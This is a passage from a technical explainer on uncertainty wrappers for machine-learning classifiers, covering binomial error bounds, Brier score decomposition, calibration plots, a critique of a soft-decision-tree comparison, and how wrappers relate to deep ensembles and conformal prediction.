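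The minimum leaf size also limits how low the estimates can go. With 200 cases and 99.9% confidence, as Groß and colleagues had, the smallest permitted leaf cannot get a bound below 3.4%, however good the classifier is. With 50 cases and 99% confidence, the minimum that Jöckel and colleagues set for the lymphocyte subtypes, the limit is 8.8%. Most leaves can be much larger than the minimum. Groß and colleagues also built a version that combines successive images of a sign, and its lowest uncertainty was 0.72%, for 65.9% of the test cases. If the same share of their roughly 110,000 calibration images had this estimate, it was based on about 72,000 images. If those images are treated as independent, the observed error rate must have been about 0.63%. More data of the same kind would therefore hardly lower the bound, and lowering it much further would require a better classifier or another quality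 factor.

After setting the bounds, the engineers test the wrapper on a third dataset by comparing its estimates with the classifier's actual mistakes. Images from one sequence resemble each other, so testing on images from the same sequences as the calibration images would be too easy. Gerber and colleagues therefore made sure that no simulated sequence appeared in both their calibration and test data. Groß and colleagues split their data by series, and Jöckel and colleagues by blood donor. If a disappointing result leads the engineers to change the tree, they need new data for the next test.

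### What is guaranteed

A 99.9% confidence level refers to the draw of the calibration data, so it does not mean that the bound holds for 999 of every 1,000 pictures. Engineers usually draw that data only once. If the draw is unlucky, the bound for a leaf is too low for every picture that reaches the leaf, in every car that uses the wrapper.

The bound also applies to the average error rate in a leaf, which can differ greatly from the risk for a single input. For example, a classifier might fail on 0.1% of the cases in one group within a leaf and 20% in another. If 90% of the cases belong to the first group, the average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. With 10,000 calibration cases and 209 errors, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 2.6%. This bound is correct for the leaf, but it is nearly eight times too low for the second group and far too high for the first.

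More calibration data would not help, because the bound would only move closer to 2.1%. The engineers need a quality factor that distinguishes the two groups. If the difficult cases are pedestrians behind parked vans, for example, the factor could be how much of a person is hidden. Until the engineers add such a factor, the guarantee is adequate for a fleet whose cars meet both groups in the usual proportions, but a delivery vehicle that mostly drives in streets full of parked vans faces a higher risk than its wrapper indicates.

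The confidence level applies to each leaf of a wrapper separately. With 30 leaves at 99.9%, the probability that at least one bound is too low can reach 3%. At 99%, the level Jöckel and colleagues used, it could reach 30%, and would be 26% if the leaves' errors were independent. Engineers who want 99.9% confidence in all 30 bounds at once can divide the permitted 0.1% among the leaves, which is the Bonferroni correction again. The bound for 200 cases without an error then rises from 3.4% to 5.0%, and the bound for 4 errors in 1,000 from 1.5% to 1.9%. These moderate increases are acceptable if a safety argument depends on every leaf. The correction is unnecessary if the argument concerns only one leaf that the engineers selected before seeing the calibration results.

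The guarantee depends on the data, which Kläs and colleagues say must be unseen, represent the target application scope and have correct labels. The binomial formula also assumes that the data points are independent, and Kläs and colleagues name correlation within the data as one of the threats. In the blood study, for instance, the 2.3 million calibration cells came from only 33 donors. The formula treats every cell as independent evidence, so its bounds can be too tight. The data can also stop being representative after calibration, when the weather, the streets or the camera change.

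Kläs and colleagues allow for wrong labels by pessimistically assuming that each one hides a dangerous failure, so they add the rate of wrong labels to the bound. If one label in a thousand is wrong, this correction takes up half of the 0.2% target in the stop-sign example. To meet the target, the test must then find fewer than 64 overlooked signs instead of fewer than 149. A single correction for all of a wrapper's leaves could still be too small for some of them. Kläs and colleagues point out that cases that are hard to label are often also hard for the classifier, so wrong labels are likely to accumulate in the leaves for fog and darkness. Engineers would need to check a sample of labels from those leaves and add a larger correction there.

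## How can one tell whether the estimates are good?

Nobody can check a single uncertainty estimate from one outcome. If a wrapper reports 20% uncertainty for a pedestrian detection and the detection is correct, the true probability of a mistake could still have been 2% or 70%. Testers therefore look at many estimates together. Among cases with an estimate of 20%, the detector should be wrong about 20% of the time. The estimates should also differ between easy and hard situations, unlike a single average error rate.

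### The Brier score and its parts

Most wrapper studies measure both properties with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each test output, the tester takes the estimated uncertainty, subtracts 1 if the output was wrong or 0 if it was right, and squares the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares, so lower is better and zero is perfect.

Suppose a test set contains ten detections, five of nearby pedestrians and five of distant ones. The wrapper's decision tree gives each nearby detection an uncertainty of 0.3 and each distant detection an uncertainty of 0.4.

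| Leaf | Outputs | Wrong | Observed error rate | Estimate | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| Far | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.40 |

In the near leaf, the wrong output contributes (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and each of the four right outputs contributes 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.85. The two leaves together give 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225.

That number means little by itself. In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed how to split it into three parts. Let *e* be the overall error rate. For each leaf *k*, let *w*<sub>k</sub> be its share of the test cases, *q*<sub>k</sub> its observed error rate and *u*<sub>k</sub> its estimate. Then

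Brier score = *e*(1 − *e*) − Σ *w*<sub>k</sub>(*q*<sub>k</sub> − *e*)² + Σ *w*<sub>k</sub>(*u*<sub>k</sub> − *q*<sub>k</sub>)².

- *Variance*, *e*(1 − *e*), is the score for giving the overall error rate as the estimate in every case. It depends only on the detector. Here *e* is 0.4, so the variance is 0.24.
- *Resolution*, the sum with the minus sign, measures how far the leaves' error rates lie from the overall rate. Both leaves are 0.2 away from it, so the resolution is 0.04.
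- *Unreliability*, the last sum, measures how far the estimates lie from the observed error rates. It is half of 0.1² plus half of 0.2², or 0.025.

The three parts give 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.025 = 0.225, as before. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its score is below the variance, which means its resolution exceeds its unreliability. The toy wrapper narrowly meets this criterion, with a score of 0.225 against a variance of 0.24.

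*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the formula in a short calculation. Within one leaf, the average square is *q*(1 − *u*)² + (1 − *q*)*u*², which equals (*u* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is the leaf's unreliability. The average of the second term over all leaves equals variance minus resolution, which wrapper researchers call *unspecificity*. In the example it is 0.20. This score would remain even if every leaf had the right estimate, so better calibration cannot reduce it. Reducing it would require a tree or a set of quality factors that separates right outputs from wrong ones more sharply.

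*Overconfidence* is the part of unreliability that comes from estimates that are too low. The far leaf, with an estimate of 0.4 and an error rate of 0.6, accounts for 0.02 of the 0.025. The other 0.005 is what Groß and colleagues call underconfidence, and it comes from the near leaf, whose estimate is too high. The Brier score doesn't distinguish between the two, so it would still be 0.225 if the far leaf's estimate were 0.8, even though the overconfidence would be zero. With an estimate of 0.8, the car would brake more often than it needs to, which is less serious than relying too much on the detector because the estimate is 0.4. Jöckel and colleagues also considered underestimates the more serious error when classifying blood cells.

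Ten cases are too few to judge a wrapper. Even if an estimate is exactly right, the observed error rate in a leaf of *n* test cases will vary around it by chance, which adds *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* to the leaf's unreliability on average. With five cases and an error rate of 0.6, that is 0.048, more than the 0.04 measured in the far leaf. With 10,000 cases at the same error rate, it is 0.000024.

### Calibration plots

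A calibration plot, or reliability diagram, shows the same comparison graphically. Each point is a group of cases, with estimated uncertainty on the horizontal axis and observed error rate on the vertical. Correct estimates lie on the diagonal. Estimates above the diagonal are overconfident, like the one for the far leaf at (0.4, 0.6). Since a wrapper reports upper bounds, its points should lie slightly below the diagonal, and closer to it where the leaves contain more calibration data.

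A decision tree's estimates are easy to plot because all the cases in a leaf share one estimate. Many other methods give almost every case its own value, so testers first have to sort the cases into bins, such as all those with estimates between 10 and 20%. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, criticise binning because the choice of bins can noticeably change the plot. A 2023 follow-up with the same main title quotes a review's warning that analysts can use this freedom to fudge their results, intentionally or not.

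Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression instead. It fits the curve that comes closest to the data without falling as the estimate rises, and the flat stretches of this curve serve as the bins. The tester doesn't have to choose any settings, but the method assumes that higher estimates go with higher error rates. Prati and Johari (2026) point out in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that where this assumption is false, some of the calibration error is counted in the resolution term.

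Good calibration is not enough by itself. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined histogram binning, which replaces a classifier's scores with the observed frequencies in fixed bins. Across seven image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes, one version of the method cut the average calibration error by more than 90%. But the Brier score worsened to more than two and a half times its original value, and the share of correct answers fell from 77.5% to 48.3%, because the binning had merged scores that the classifiers needed to tell the classes apart. A ranking by calibration error alone would have put this version first.

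A point on the diagonal can also be an average of very different cases, such as fully visible pedestrians and half-hidden ones. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) treats the information lost through such grouping separately from miscalibration. A calibration plot cannot show this loss, so testers have to split the cases by something the tree does not already use.

### What a good score can hide

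The Brier score is least sensitive to proportional mistakes in an estimate when the error rate is low, which is where accuracy matters most for a safety function. Suppose a leaf has an error rate of 1% and an estimate of 0.1%. The estimate is ten times too low but adds only 0.000081 to the leaf's score. An estimate of 40% where the true rate is 45% adds 0.0025, about thirty times as much. A car would probably not rely on the detector at an error rate of either 40% or 45%, but with the estimate of 0.1% it would rely on outputs that fail ten times as often as estimated.

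Rare situations are easy to miss for a similar reason. If the wrapper gives an uncertainty of 5% in dense fog, the detector misses 60% of the pedestrians there, and fog makes up 1% of the test cases, the fog adds only 0.003 to the overall score. Nobody would notice that in a total of 0.12. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating a component's performance in each situation, gives an example that uses a plain performance figure. Pooling all situations gave an estimate of 65.3% of objects found, with almost no statistical uncertainty. This figure hid a collapse in performance in fog at dawn or dusk, for which there was also little data.

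Scores from different detectors are not comparable either. If a detector is wrong in 0.5% of cases, a wrapper whose uncertainty estimate was always zero would score 0.005. That looks far better than the 0.12 or so that wrappers achieve on harder tasks, even though every estimate is overconfident. A constant estimate of 0.5% would do slightly better, scoring 0.004975, which is the detector's variance.

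### What each part of a wrapper contributes

In their 2020 study of pedestrian detection, Kläs and Jöckel used the components of the Brier score to examine four steps in building a wrapper: defining the scope, clustering the cases with a tree, calibrating the leaves and adding confidence limits. According to their poster, each step improved a different component.

Checking the scope lowered the variance. Suppose a detector fails on 25% of the pedestrians within 25 metres and on 80% of those further away, and a tenth of all pedestrians are further away. The overall error rate is 30.5% and the variance is 0.212. Excluding the distant pedestrians lowers the variance to 0.188 because the remaining cases are easier. This is a real improvement for a car that ignores the detector beyond 25 metres, but the estimates for nearby pedestrians are no better than before. Two wrappers can therefore be compared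 by Brier score only on the same test cases.

Clustering raised the resolution, which is zero if every case gets the same estimate. Calibration with fresh data made the estimates more reliable because it replaced the error rates from the tree's training data, which were too low.

Confidence limits made overconfidence less likely, but they also raise the Brier score. If a leaf has 100 errors in 1,000 calibration cases, the binomial bound at 99.99% confidence is about 14%. If the true error rate is 10%, using this bound as the estimate adds about 0.0016 to the leaf's Brier score. Engineers who tuned a wrapper for the lowest Brier score would therefore leave out the confidence limit, since its benefit shows up only in the overconfidence component.

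### Five softer alternatives to the tree

The tree uses sharp thresholds, so its estimates can jump when an input changes slightly, for instance when a pedestrian is 15.1 metres away instead of 14.9. Gerber and colleagues looked for methods whose estimates change more smoothly, but which are still easy to interpret, run fast enough and estimate uncertainty about as well as the tree.

A literature search and a look through a common software library produced five candidates:

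- A *random forest* averages many ordinary trees, each grown on a different random sample of the training data. Its estimates still jump, but in smaller steps.
- A *fuzzy decision tree* divides each case between several branches.
- A *fuzzy random forest* averages several fuzzy trees.
- A *soft decision tree* also divides each case between branches, using an S-shaped curve whose steepness it learns from the data. If the curve is very steep, the soft tree behaves like an ordinary one.
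- *Bagged soft decision trees* are an average of several soft trees.

Gerber and colleagues excluded boosting, which builds a series of trees and gives them different weights, because they expected the result to be hard to interpret. For the same reason, they simplified the soft trees to use only the most informative factor at each branching point, instead of all factors as in the original method. This makes the trees easier to read but may have made them less accurate.

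The object detector was YOLOv3, a widely used model from 2018, with weights its developers had trained on ordinary photographs. Gerber and colleagues applied it to their simulated CARLA images without tuning it. They grew all six models on the same training data, calibrated them at 99.99% confidence, and tested them, using about 400,000 cases for each step. The variance was 0.2028, which implies that the detector was wrong in about 28% of the test cases.

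| Method | Brier score | Unspecificity | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.1218 | 0.1211 | 0.0007 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest | 0.1191 | 0.0065 | 0.1126 | 0.0592 |
| Fuzzy decision tree | 0.1357 | 0.0125 | 0.1232 | 0.0762 |
| Fuzzy random forest | 0.1380 | 0.0041 | 0.1339 | 0.0861 |
| Soft decision tree | 0.1624 | 0.00001 | 0.1624 | 0.1066 |
| Bagged soft trees | 0.1628 | 0.00001 | 0.1628 | 0.1075 |

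The ordinary tree did well. Its Brier score is 40% below the variance, so rain, distance and the other factors explained a good part of the detector's mistakes. Its unreliability of 0.00066 means that its estimates typically differ from the observed error rate by 2.6 percentage points. Almost all of that gap comes from cautious estimates, which put the error rate too high, and the 99.99% bound would produce a margin of about this size in leaves with roughly 2,500 calibration cases.

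The tree's overconfidence is 7.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, not zero, so the test error rate was above the bound in at least one leaf. If that leaf held 1% of the test cases, its error rate exceeded the bound by less than one percentage point. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the test error rate also varies by chance. With calibration and test sets of equal size, about one leaf in 230 would exceed its bound in the test even if every assumption held.

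Gerber and colleagues concluded that the softer methods have much better resolution than the tree but worse reliability and a bias towards overconfidence. They therefore considered random forests less attractive than trees in many cases, despite the forests' slightly better Brier score.

### Why the table is misleading

The soft tree's unspecificity of 0.00001 is implausibly low. Unspecificity is the score that remains after perfect recalibration, so if this value were real, an engineer could replace each of the soft tree's estimates with the matching error rate and know almost exactly which detections were wrong. Weather, distance and the other recorded factors cannot provide that much information about individual images. It would also be odd for the two methods with the best resolution to have the worst Brier scores.

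The more likely explanation is how the decomposition groups the test cases. Gerber and colleagues describe no binning, and the numbers fit a calculation in which each distinct estimate forms its own group. For the ordinary tree, these groups are its leaves, which contain many cases. A soft tree mixes the values of its leaves in slightly different proportions for almost every case, so nearly every group contains a single case and its observed error rate can only be 0 or 1. Prati and Johari prove that if all estimates are distinct, resolution equals the variance and unreliability equals the entire Brier score, however good the estimates are.

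The ten detections from the beginning show how large the effect is. Suppose the wrapper adds a different tiny amount to each estimate, so that the near leaf's 0.3 becomes 0.3001, 0.3002 and so on. No car would behave differently, and the Brier score would still be 0.225 to three decimal places. But unspecificity falls from 0.20 to zero, and unreliability rises from 0.025 to 0.225. Overconfidence rises from 0.02 to 0.157, because each wrong output is now its own group with an error rate of 100%, which the wrapper underestimated. Even if the two leaves' estimates had been exactly right, at 0.2 and 0.6, this calculation would have given an overconfidence of 0.112.

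The same thing would happen to the study's ordinary tree if a tiny random number were added to each of its estimates. It would still score 0.1218, but its unspecificity would be near zero and its unreliability near 0.12, much like the random forest's.

The other rows also fit this explanation. A random forest has a limited number of leaf combinations, so some cases share an estimate and a little unspecificity remains. The fuzzy random forest has less unspecificity than the single fuzzy tree, as expected if averaging several trees produces more distinct values. Between 53 and 66% of the softer methods' unreliability counts as overconfidence, but this apparent bias is not informative either, since the share would be 72% for a perfectly calibrated method that gave values very close to 28% for every case.

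Only the total Brier scores can be compared fairly, because they don't depend on grouping. A method's true unspecificity cannot exceed its Brier score, and the random forest's Brier score of 0.1191 is below the tree's unspecificity of 0.1211, so the forest separated easy cases from hard ones at least slightly better than the tree did. The decomposition in the table gives the same ranking, but for the wrong reason. The fuzzy methods' Brier scores were 11 to 13% worse than the tree's, and the soft trees' were 33 to 34% worse. All of these methods did better than a constant estimate of 28%.

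### What a binned rerun would have to show

The soft trees may have scored poorly because their estimates are wrong, or because the estimates are roughly right but too similar to one another. The published numbers are not enough to tell which.

There is good reason to suspect that some of the estimates are wrong. In an ordinary tree, each binomial bound applies to exactly the cases that receive it. A fuzzy or soft tree averages the values of several leaves, and an average of valid bounds may not be a valid bound for the cases in between. Suppose the leaf for near pedestrians gives 10%, the leaf for distant ones gives 50%, and a pedestrian halfway between gets 30%. If the detector fails on 45% of pedestrians at that distance, the estimate is 15 percentage points too low, even though both leaves are correct.

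Testers could sort the 400,884 test cases by estimate, divide them into 40 bins of about 10,000, and compare the average estimate in each bin with the observed error rate. With bins of this size, chance would add only about 0.00002 to the unreliability. Images from the same simulated sequence resemble each other, so testers should calculate the margins of error by resampling whole sequences instead of single images.

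Testers could call the soft trees miscalibrated if the observed error rates differed from the estimates by more than these margins, and if the difference persisted with 20 or 80 bins or with isotonic regression. They could call the trees overconfident only if the observed rates were above the estimates. Rates somewhat below the estimates would be normal for a method calibrated at 99.99% confidence.

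The soft tree's Brier score is 0.041 higher than the ordinary tree's. If miscalibration alone were responsible, the estimates would have to be off by about 20 percentage points on average, which would be obvious in any calibration plot. If the points in that plot instead lay as close to the diagonal as the ordinary tree's, nearly all of the soft tree's Brier score of 0.162 would be unspecificity. Its resolution would be about 0.041, half that of the ordinary tree, and its estimates would stay too close to the overall error rate. The simplification to one factor per branching point would then be a plausible cause.

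Prati and Johari show that the binned decomposition is exact only for a modified method that gives every case the average estimate of its bin. This modified method can score better or worse than the original, so a rerun should report both Brier scores to show how much binning changed the score. Isotonic regression avoids the problem because its components add up to the original score.

The remedy also depends on whether the estimates are wrong or merely uninformative. If they are wrong, engineers can correct them by sorting the calibration cases into bins according to the soft tree's output and calculating a binomial bound for each bin. That would restore the guarantee, but the estimates would jump slightly between neighbouring bins. Resin's results suggest that smoothing such steps need not harm calibration. On CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, interpolating between the steps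 of an isotonic fit lowered the Brier score slightly and left the miscalibration unchanged. Interpolated bounds would again lack a formal guarantee, however. If the estimates are merely uninformative, neither binning nor smoothing would help, and the engineers would have to grow better trees.

The ordinary tree remains the safer choice until someone publishes such a rerun, but the study does not show that the softer methods are dangerous.

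### Judging estimates by the decisions they support

Even a correct decomposition doesn't show whether the estimates help anyone make decisions. A car that receives a detector's output can rely on it or slow down. If relying on a wrong output is 99 times as harmful as slowing down unnecessarily, the car minimizes average harm by slowing down whenever the uncertainty is above 1%. The threshold depends on this ratio, and is 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

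*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) applies a known result about such choices to common measures. The Brier score corresponds to the average loss over all thresholds between 0 and 100%, equally weighted. Thresholds below 2%, which matter most when mistakes are very serious, therefore get only 2% of the weight. Accuracy corresponds to the single threshold of 50%. The expected calibration error, a popular average of the gaps in a binned calibration plot, does not correspond to any weighting of thresholds, so a better value may not mean better decisions.

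Equal weighting can hide a difference in losses. Suppose the detector is wrong in 1.5% of the cases in a leaf, and one wrapper estimates 0.5% while another estimates 2.5%. Both are off by one percentage point, so their Brier scores are equal. With the threshold at 1%, a car using the first wrapper relies on the detector. In 1,000 cases it makes 15 mistakes, each with a loss of 99 units, for a total of 1,485. A car using the second wrapper slows down every time. This is unnecessary in 985 cases, each with a loss of 1 unit, for a total of 985.

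Schneider and colleagues propose averaging the losses with weights that reflect plausible costs. In tests on benchmark datasets, the resulting measures ranked models much as the actual decisions did, as one would expect, since the tests used the same types of decision from which the measures were built. Their case studies are a harder test. In one, a wind farm operator has to decide whether to offer electricity a day ahead, and the payoffs depend on the market. On a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), the median agreement was 0.16 for the new measures, 0.09 for the best conventional measure and −0.24 for the expected calibration error. The advantage is modest, and in some of the repeated samples even the new measures ranked the models in roughly the wrong order.

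For wrappers, this kind of evaluation would reveal a weakness that the Brier score does not show. The eight-leaf example tree by Gerber and colleagues separates easy cases from hard ones, with uncertainties from 5% to 93%. But a car that slows down whenever the uncertainty exceeds 1% would slow down in every leaf, so the wrapper would not change any of its decisions.

Average cost is not the right standard for every safety function, however. If an engineer has to show that a risk stays below a fixed limit, smoother driving on clear days cannot make up for exceeding that limit in fog, so overconfidence in each leaf is the more relevant measure. Testers could serve both purposes by reporting, for several low uncertainty thresholds, the share of cases below the threshold and the detector's error rate in those cases. Groß and colleagues gave part of this information when they reported that 65.9%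 of their test cases had an uncertainty of 0.72%. The comparison of softer trees has no such figures, so it does not show whether the random forest or the ordinary tree would let a car rely on its detector more often at the same risk.

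## Does a wrapper do better than the model's own confidence or conformal prediction?

A car can get uncertainty estimates for its traffic-sign classifier without a wrapper, either from the classifier's own scores or from conformal prediction, which turns those scores into a set of possible signs. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE compared wrappers with in-model estimates in 2021, and with both alternatives in 2023. The methods provide different information, so which one does better depends partly on what information the car needs.

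### How networks estimate their own uncertainty

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each possible answer. The softmax function turns these numbers into scores that add up to 1. The score for answer *i* is

e<sup>*z*<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ e<sup>*z*<sub>j</sub></sup>,

where *z*<sub>i</sub> is the number for that answer and the sum runs over all answers. If the classifier produces 4 for "speed limit 50", 2 for "speed limit 80" and 1 for "speed limit 30", the scores are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Treating the top score as a probability gives an uncertainty of 16%.

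These scores tend to be too high because a network that already classifies its training pictures correctly can still improve its training result by making the winning number larger. This pushes the scores towards 1 without making the network more accurate on new pictures.

Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all the numbers by a constant that engineers choose on held-out data. With a constant of 2, the scores in the example become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The classifier's output is still "speed limit 50", but with an uncertainty of 37%. But a single constant can correct the scores only on average. If the classifier is overconfident in fog and about right in clear air, the corrected scores will still be too high in fog and will now be too low in clear air.

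The deep ensemble method of *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their scores. If five networks give "speed limit 50" scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60, the average is 0.80, and the spread between the scores is a further sign of uncertainty. The scores are usually close together on pictures like those in the training data and differ more on unfamiliar ones.

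Five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one, and versions that need less may lose the benefit. In BatchEnsemble, for example, the members share most of their weights. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it was essentially equivalent to a single network.

Averaging alone also doesn't calibrate the scores. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* showed that it generally makes predictions less confident, which improves calibration only if the individual networks are overconfident. For example, if one network gives 0.9 to "50" and another gives 0.9 to "80", neither answer can average more than 0.5. Networks trained with mixup, a common technique that blends pairs of training pictures, are typically underconfident already, and averaging makes this worse. An ensemble may therefore need calibration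 on held-out data, as a single network does.

All members of an ensemble also receive the same image and usually learn from the same data. If the training data contained no snow-covered signs, the networks may all agree on the same wrong answer. A wrapper can also miss these errors if snow is not one of its quality factors. But if snow is a factor and the calibration data include it, the leaf for snowy signs records the errors even when every network is confident.

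### Wrappers compared with ensembles

Jöckel and Kläs compared wrappers with deep ensembles in a 2021 study on traffic signs. In a later paper on blood cells, Jöckel and colleagues called those results promising but gave no figures, so the later paper does not show how large any advantage was or when the ensemble did better.

Whether a comparison between a wrapper and an ensemble is fair depends on what information each receives. If researchers add artificial rain to the pictures and give the wrapper the exact amount, the wrapper has better information than it would in a real car, while the ensemble receives only the pictures. The wrapper also uses calibration data that a plain ensemble does not. A fair test would give the wrapper realistic, noisy sensor readings and use the same calibration data to correct the ensemble's scores.

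In principle, the wrapper has an advantage when training data is limited. A classifier trained on too few pictures makes more mistakes, but its confidence scores don't necessarily fall to match. The wrapper's uncertainty bounds do rise, because they are calculated from the classifier's mistakes on separate data. However, the wrapper needs enough of this calibration data, so engineers who are short of labelled pictures have to decide how many to hold back from training.

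A wrapper can also use the model's output as a quality factor, which makes the choice between the two less strict. In the blood-cell study, always estimating the overall error rate for lymphocytes would give a Brier score of 0.00468. A wrapper that used only the strengths of the fluorescent signals scored 0.00311, or 34% lower. Adding the classifier's yes-or-no answer lowered the score to 0.00286, and also adding the density of neighbouring cells lowered it to 0.00259. For natural killer cells, the signals alone lowered the score by 22% and the best combination lowered it by 35%.

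Jöckel and colleagues used the classifier's answer but not its score. An engineer could also let the tree split on an ensemble's average score, alongside rain and distance. The binomial bounds would remain valid, and the tree could separate two pictures with the same weather if the networks were confident about one and divided about the other. However, the tree would be harder to interpret, because an engineer can't tell what to fix from "the average score is below 0.8" as they can from "the lens is dirty".

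### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction's guarantee holds for any trained model and any data distribution (*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, 2021). The simplest version, split conformal prediction, sets some data aside for calibration, as a wrapper does.

Suppose engineers want sets that contain the true traffic sign 80% of the time, and they have nine calibration pictures.

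1. They run the classifier on each picture and subtract the score of the true sign from 1. A high result means that the classifier gave the true sign little support. In order, the nine results are 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.11, 0.18, 0.30, 0.55, 0.72 and 0.93.
2. They add 1 to the number of pictures, which gives 10, and multiply by 0.8. The answer is 8, so the threshold is the eighth-smallest result, 0.72.
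3. For a new picture, they include every sign whose result would be at most 0.72, which means every sign with a score of at least 0.28.

If the classifier gives "50" a score of 0.95 on a clear day, the set contains only that sign. If it gives 0.46 to "50", 0.31 to "80" and 0.15 to "30" on a rainy day, the set is {50, 80}.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new picture comes from the same source as the nine calibration pictures, its result for the true sign is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It is at or below the threshold if it takes one of the first eight places, which happens with probability 80%. The guarantee doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy, although a poor classifier produces larger sets.

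Whether a set is useful depends on what the system can do with it. A car that receives {50, 80} can drive at 50. But a pedestrian detector has only two possible answers, so a set containing both gives no information. The same problem arises when classifying blood cells as either one type or the rest.

Engineers could try to turn the sets into an uncertainty for a single answer. In the rainy picture, the sign "80" has a result of 0.69. If they lower the target to 70%, the threshold becomes the seventh-smallest result, 0.55, so "80" drops out and the set contains only "50". The 70% is an average over all pictures, most of which are much clearer, so it isn't the probability that "50" is right here. Among rainy pictures like this one, "50" might be wrong half the time.

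### Average coverage and coverage in fog

*Coverage* is the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the true answer. Conformal prediction guarantees *marginal* coverage, which is an average over all inputs. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that this guarantee assumes the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Conditional* coverage would mean reaching the target coverage for each kind of input separately.

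Overall coverage can differ widely from coverage in a particular condition, such as fog. If 90% of pictures show clear air and the rest show fog, prediction sets that contain the true sign in 92% of the clear pictures and only 72% of the foggy ones still have 90% coverage overall. The effect also occurs with real images, where Taylor and colleagues' detector exceeded its limit for missed objects in fog.

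The same problem arises when a car relies only on prediction sets with a single sign. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 sets contain the true sign, which is 90% coverage, and that 600 sets have one sign and 400 have several. If 396 of the larger sets contain the true sign, only 504 of the 600 single-sign sets do. The car would then act on a wrong sign for 16% of the pictures with single-sign sets, although the advertised error rate is 10%.

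With limited data and no further assumptions, no method can guarantee the target coverage for every individual input unless it accepts uselessly large sets. Engineers can, however, guarantee it for groups of inputs. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) describes group-balanced conformal prediction, which calculates a separate threshold for each group. To reach 90% coverage in both clear air and fog, the method might require a score of at least 0.65 in clear air, so that every set contains at most one sign, but only 0.07 in fog, where sets of four or five signs become common.

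Group-balanced conformal prediction, like a wrapper with its leaves, divides the inputs into groups and uses separate calibration data for each. It fixes the error rate and enlarges the prediction set in difficult situations, whereas a wrapper keeps the classifier's single answer and reports higher uncertainty. Both methods' guarantees hold only on average within a group.

The methods also usually find their groups in different ways. A wrapper uses a tree fitted to the training data to find conditions in which error rates differ, while an engineer using group-balanced prediction typically picks the groups, for example by dividing the inputs into regions. The engineer could also use a tree, as long as it is grown on data other than the calibration data.

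### When calibration data are scarce

The usual conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as inputs. A developer normally has only one calibration set, so the coverage they get may be above or below the target. This matters more when the data is divided into groups, because each group has fewer calibration cases.

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues study this for surrogate models, fast approximations of slow simulations such as those of air flow around an aircraft. These models need intervals around a predicted number instead of sets of answers, but the calculation is the same. If the threshold is the *m*-th smallest of *n* calibration results, the true coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters *m* and *n* − *m* + 1. The distribution has mean *m*/(*n* + 1) and gets narrower as *n* grows.

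With 100 calibration cases and a target of 90%, conformal predictors have a mean coverage of 90.1%. But about 46% of them have a true coverage below 90%, and about 10% have one below 86%. With 1,000 cases, the typical deviation in coverage shrinks from about 3 percentage points to about 1.

The remedy that Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose is to choose a minimum coverage and a confidence level, and to raise the threshold until the predictor reaches that minimum with that confidence. The beta distribution gives the following thresholds for 90% coverage:

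| Calibration cases | Threshold for 90% on average | Threshold for at least 90% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28th smallest | 30th smallest |
| 100 | 91st smallest | 96th smallest |
| 1,000 | 901st smallest | 916th smallest |

With fewer than 29 cases, even the largest result is too low for the stronger guarantee. That guarantee also widens the intervals, by about a fifth with 100 cases and normally distributed errors. As the calibration set grows, the two thresholds move closer together as a share of the data, so the extra width matters mainly for small groups.

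This second guarantee is the same kind of statement that a wrapper makes, and it follows from the same binomial formula. If the threshold is the 96th of 100 results, four calibration cases lie above it. At 95% confidence, the wrapper's formula gives an upper bound of 8.9% for four errors in 100 and 10.2% for five. Four is therefore the most that a 10% limit allows with either method. Statisticians have used such statements since Samuel Wilks described tolerance limits in 1941.

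Conformal prediction can match the wrapper's statistical guarantee here. For a group of 200 cases, ordinary conformal prediction can guarantee up to 99.5% coverage on average. If the guarantee has to hold with 99.9% confidence, the coverage drops to 96.6%, which corresponds exactly to the 3.4% bound of a wrapper leaf with 200 cases and no errors. A fair comparison needs the same kind of guarantee for both methods, or the conformal predictor will look more precise than it is.

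### The 2023 comparison

*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares wrappers and conformal prediction with an in-model baseline, both for estimating the uncertainty of a single answer and for producing sets of answers. It also introduces a method that combines the two.

For single answers, the wrapper's estimates were the most reliable, meaning they agreed best with the observed error rates. Jöckel and colleagues point out that conformal prediction was not designed for this task, so its weaker result here is little evidence about its value elsewhere. The comparison with the in-model baseline is more informative, because that method is meant to estimate the uncertainty of each answer.

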